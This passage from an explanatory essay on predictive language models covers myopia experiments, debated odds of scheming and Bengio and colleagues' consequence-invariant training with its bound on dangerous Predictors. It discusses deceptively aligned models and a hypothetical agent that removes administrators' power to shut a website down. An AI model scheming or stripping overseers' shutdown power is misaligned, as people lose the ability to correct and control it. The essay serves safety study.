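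These results are strong evidence against assuming that a system built on a language model will be harmless. They are weaker evidence about pure prediction, because harmful behaviour in a finished assistant has at least two possible sources, and testing the assistant can't separate their effects. Bengio and colleagues think that a model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating text, and that RLHF worsens the problem by rewarding outputs for their effects on the people who rate them.

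*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested a narrower kind of myopia. A transformer can reuse calculations from earlier positions in a text at later ones. Ordinary training therefore adjusts the calculation at each position both to predict the next token and to help with later tokens. The paper compared ordinary models with models trained "myopically", without the part of the training signal that passes from later losses back to earlier positions. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, its calculations must help with later tokens in ways that make its prediction of the next token somewhat worse. If they do equally well, the calculations that help predict the next token also help with later ones.

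In an artificial task, small transformers read a series of random numbers. At most positions they only had to repeat the current number, but at some they had to add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers. Calculating each sine when its number arrives is much easier than calculating all ten at the end, but it doesn't help with the current position. The ordinary models learned to do it anyway. When the sum was required 30% of the time, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero. Even when the sum was required only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the stored values were never used, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10.

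With natural language, Wu and colleagues found little of this preparation in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They found more in larger models, and the amount was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

So next-token training does not make a model myopic from one token to the next, and larger models seem to prepare more for later tokens. But this is far from manipulation, because the training text was fixed. The models could store calculations that would be useful for later tokens, but they could not make the text itself easier to predict. A model that does this may still be myopic in Rubi and Johannes's sense if we count the whole document as one prediction. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues come closer to the dangerous case, because their programs could change the data they would later predict, and some learned to do so.

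### How likely scheming is without reward training

A scheming, or deceptively aligned, model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that prediction is the easiest goal to give a model reliably, because it is so simple. The paper also lists other things a trained language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to minimise its loss, and a deceptive agent that seeks power.

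In a later online discussion, one of the paper's co-authors estimated a chance of about 1% that text prediction, alone or with light further training, would produce a coherent schemer. Another participant pointed out that the co-author had earlier given 30% for what looked like a similar case. The co-author replied that the 30% also covered models with heavier further training, and raised the 1% to 5%, in line with an estimate of 5–10% from an earlier talk.

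The critic also suggested about 5%, but for a much more extreme system, a model that could replace all human experts after text prediction alone, without reward training or writing out long chains of reasoning. Such a model would have to do a lot of reasoning internally, where nobody could read it, and the critic thought scheming was plausible under those conditions.

They disagreed more about the reasons. The critic didn't accept that prediction is an especially simple goal. A perfect predictor's target is the text that a particular collection and filtering process would have returned, and it isn't clear why that should be simpler than the score that a particular group of raters would have given. The critic was more persuaded by the arguments that models trained only on text are less aware of their own situation and more likely to be myopic.

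These percentages are personal judgements about different hypothetical systems, so it means little that both are near 5%. Both people also treated reward training as a reason for greater concern, which is more informative. Neither estimate covers the heavily reward-trained assistants that most people use in 2026.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to make their Predictor safe through its training, so that nobody has to inspect the finished model's reasoning. They require consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on the observed or predicted effects of people using the model's predictions. This is the ban on feedback described earlier. The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences. For example, training may penalise it for forecasting a war incorrectly, but not for causing a war through its predictions.

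They also give a mathematical definition based on symmetry. If two futures are equally likely beforehand and differ only in their labels, training has to treat them alike. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. People's reactions to the published forecast make any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step right come true. Nothing in this world distinguishes left from right, so a fully symmetric Predictor has to assign the same probability to a step right from position 3 as to a step left from position −3.

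This prevents the Predictor from steering the marker towards position 5, for example. To do that, it would have to forecast a 75% chance of a step to the right at both 3 and −3, but if it forecasts 75% at 3, symmetry requires 25% at −3. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because forecasting 25% at 3 and 75% at −3 is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

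They prove that the ideal answers, those of the exact posterior, have this symmetry. A partly trained Predictor's answers usually don't, because its errors are asymmetric. They therefore require only that the training process be symmetric. Starting from mirrored networks, it must be as likely to produce a Predictor that steers towards −5 as one that steers towards 5. This removes any bias towards one of the two goals, but they need a separate argument to show that both kinds of Predictor are rare.

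### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues first choose a harmful event. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training error and define two quantities:

- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
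- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band.

The result is that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

For a numerical case, suppose there are only two bands and training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most 1,000.

| Band | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training, at most | Chance that training ends in this band |
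|---|---|---|---|
| Higher error | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 10% |
| Lower error | 4 in a billion | 4 in a million | 90% |

The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7 in a million. The formula treats every band as the worst one, so it gives 1,000 × 4 in a billion, or 4 in a million. If training could multiply the dangerous fraction by a billion, the bound would be 4, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

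The proof extends the calculation in this example to any number of bands. It is correct, but the whole difficulty is in showing that the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues assume that *C*_bad exists and argue informally that both factors are small. They say that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice.

They argue that *R*_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

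Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and without it the number could be completely different. A Predictor with one general mistake, such as predicting that people who joke about their distress are in no danger, could misjudge thousands of messages in the same way. If one Predictor in a million had a mistake of this kind that was enough to cause the harm, *R*_shell would be at least one in a million. A hidden goal would also be a single source of coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern of answers would still be rare, whatever produced it. Their more detailed version of the bound includes a term for the possibility that random networks favour such patterns, but they don't estimate the size of that term.

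The case for a small *C*_bad is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Consequence-invariance makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such accidents by checking whether quantities that affect training, such as gradient size, can predict which of several networks with similar error are dangerous. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, especially since it is almost impossible to find a random network with very low error.

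If training reached the exact posterior, neither factor would be needed. The system would be safe if a perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail was safe, which is a further assumption. In practice, training stops earlier, and the bound is meant for that case. It covers harm from a single Predictor's own hidden aims, but not misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or several Predictors that influence each other.

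### Agents built around predictors

Even a Predictor with no goals at all can be the main component of an agent. A short program is enough:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve a given goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the prompt and start again.

Suppose an agent consists of the Predictor and a program that takes the action with the highest predicted chance of keeping a website online. The Predictor estimates a 95% chance that the site will still be up next month if the program does nothing special, and 97% if it first removes the administrators' power to shut the site down. The program therefore removes that power. Both estimates are honest, and the Predictor may be myopic and consequence-blind. The goal is in the line of code that picks the larger number, and a more accurate Predictor would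 make the agent better at achieving it.

The measure of success can also fail, as in the SmartVault example. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a system that picks the action predicted to show the most happy people on camera. Such a system could easily choose an action after which people only look happy.

Other programs contain no explicit goal. They ask a language model what a capable assistant would type next, run the answer as a computer command, and add the result to the prompt. The aims then belong to the character the model is predicting. A character normally lasts only as long as its text, but the growing record of commands and results lets this one pursue a plan for days, even if the model has no memory between calls.

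Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor isn't. They want any goals to be written in code that people can inspect, and the Predictor to estimate the risk of each action before the program takes it. In the website example, the guardrail would check whether removing the administrators' power makes a loss of human control more likely. The program would also need a safe default for when the guardrail blocks an action mid-task.

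Bengio and colleagues would allow the Predictor's own system to search databases or run simulations if this makes its current answer more accurate. The system may use the results in that answer, but developers may not use them to train the Predictor to steer events. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of full agents to later work. If developers trained the Predictor on how well an agent's actions turned out, they would be selecting it for its effects on the world, and the argument that *C*_bad is small would no longer apply.
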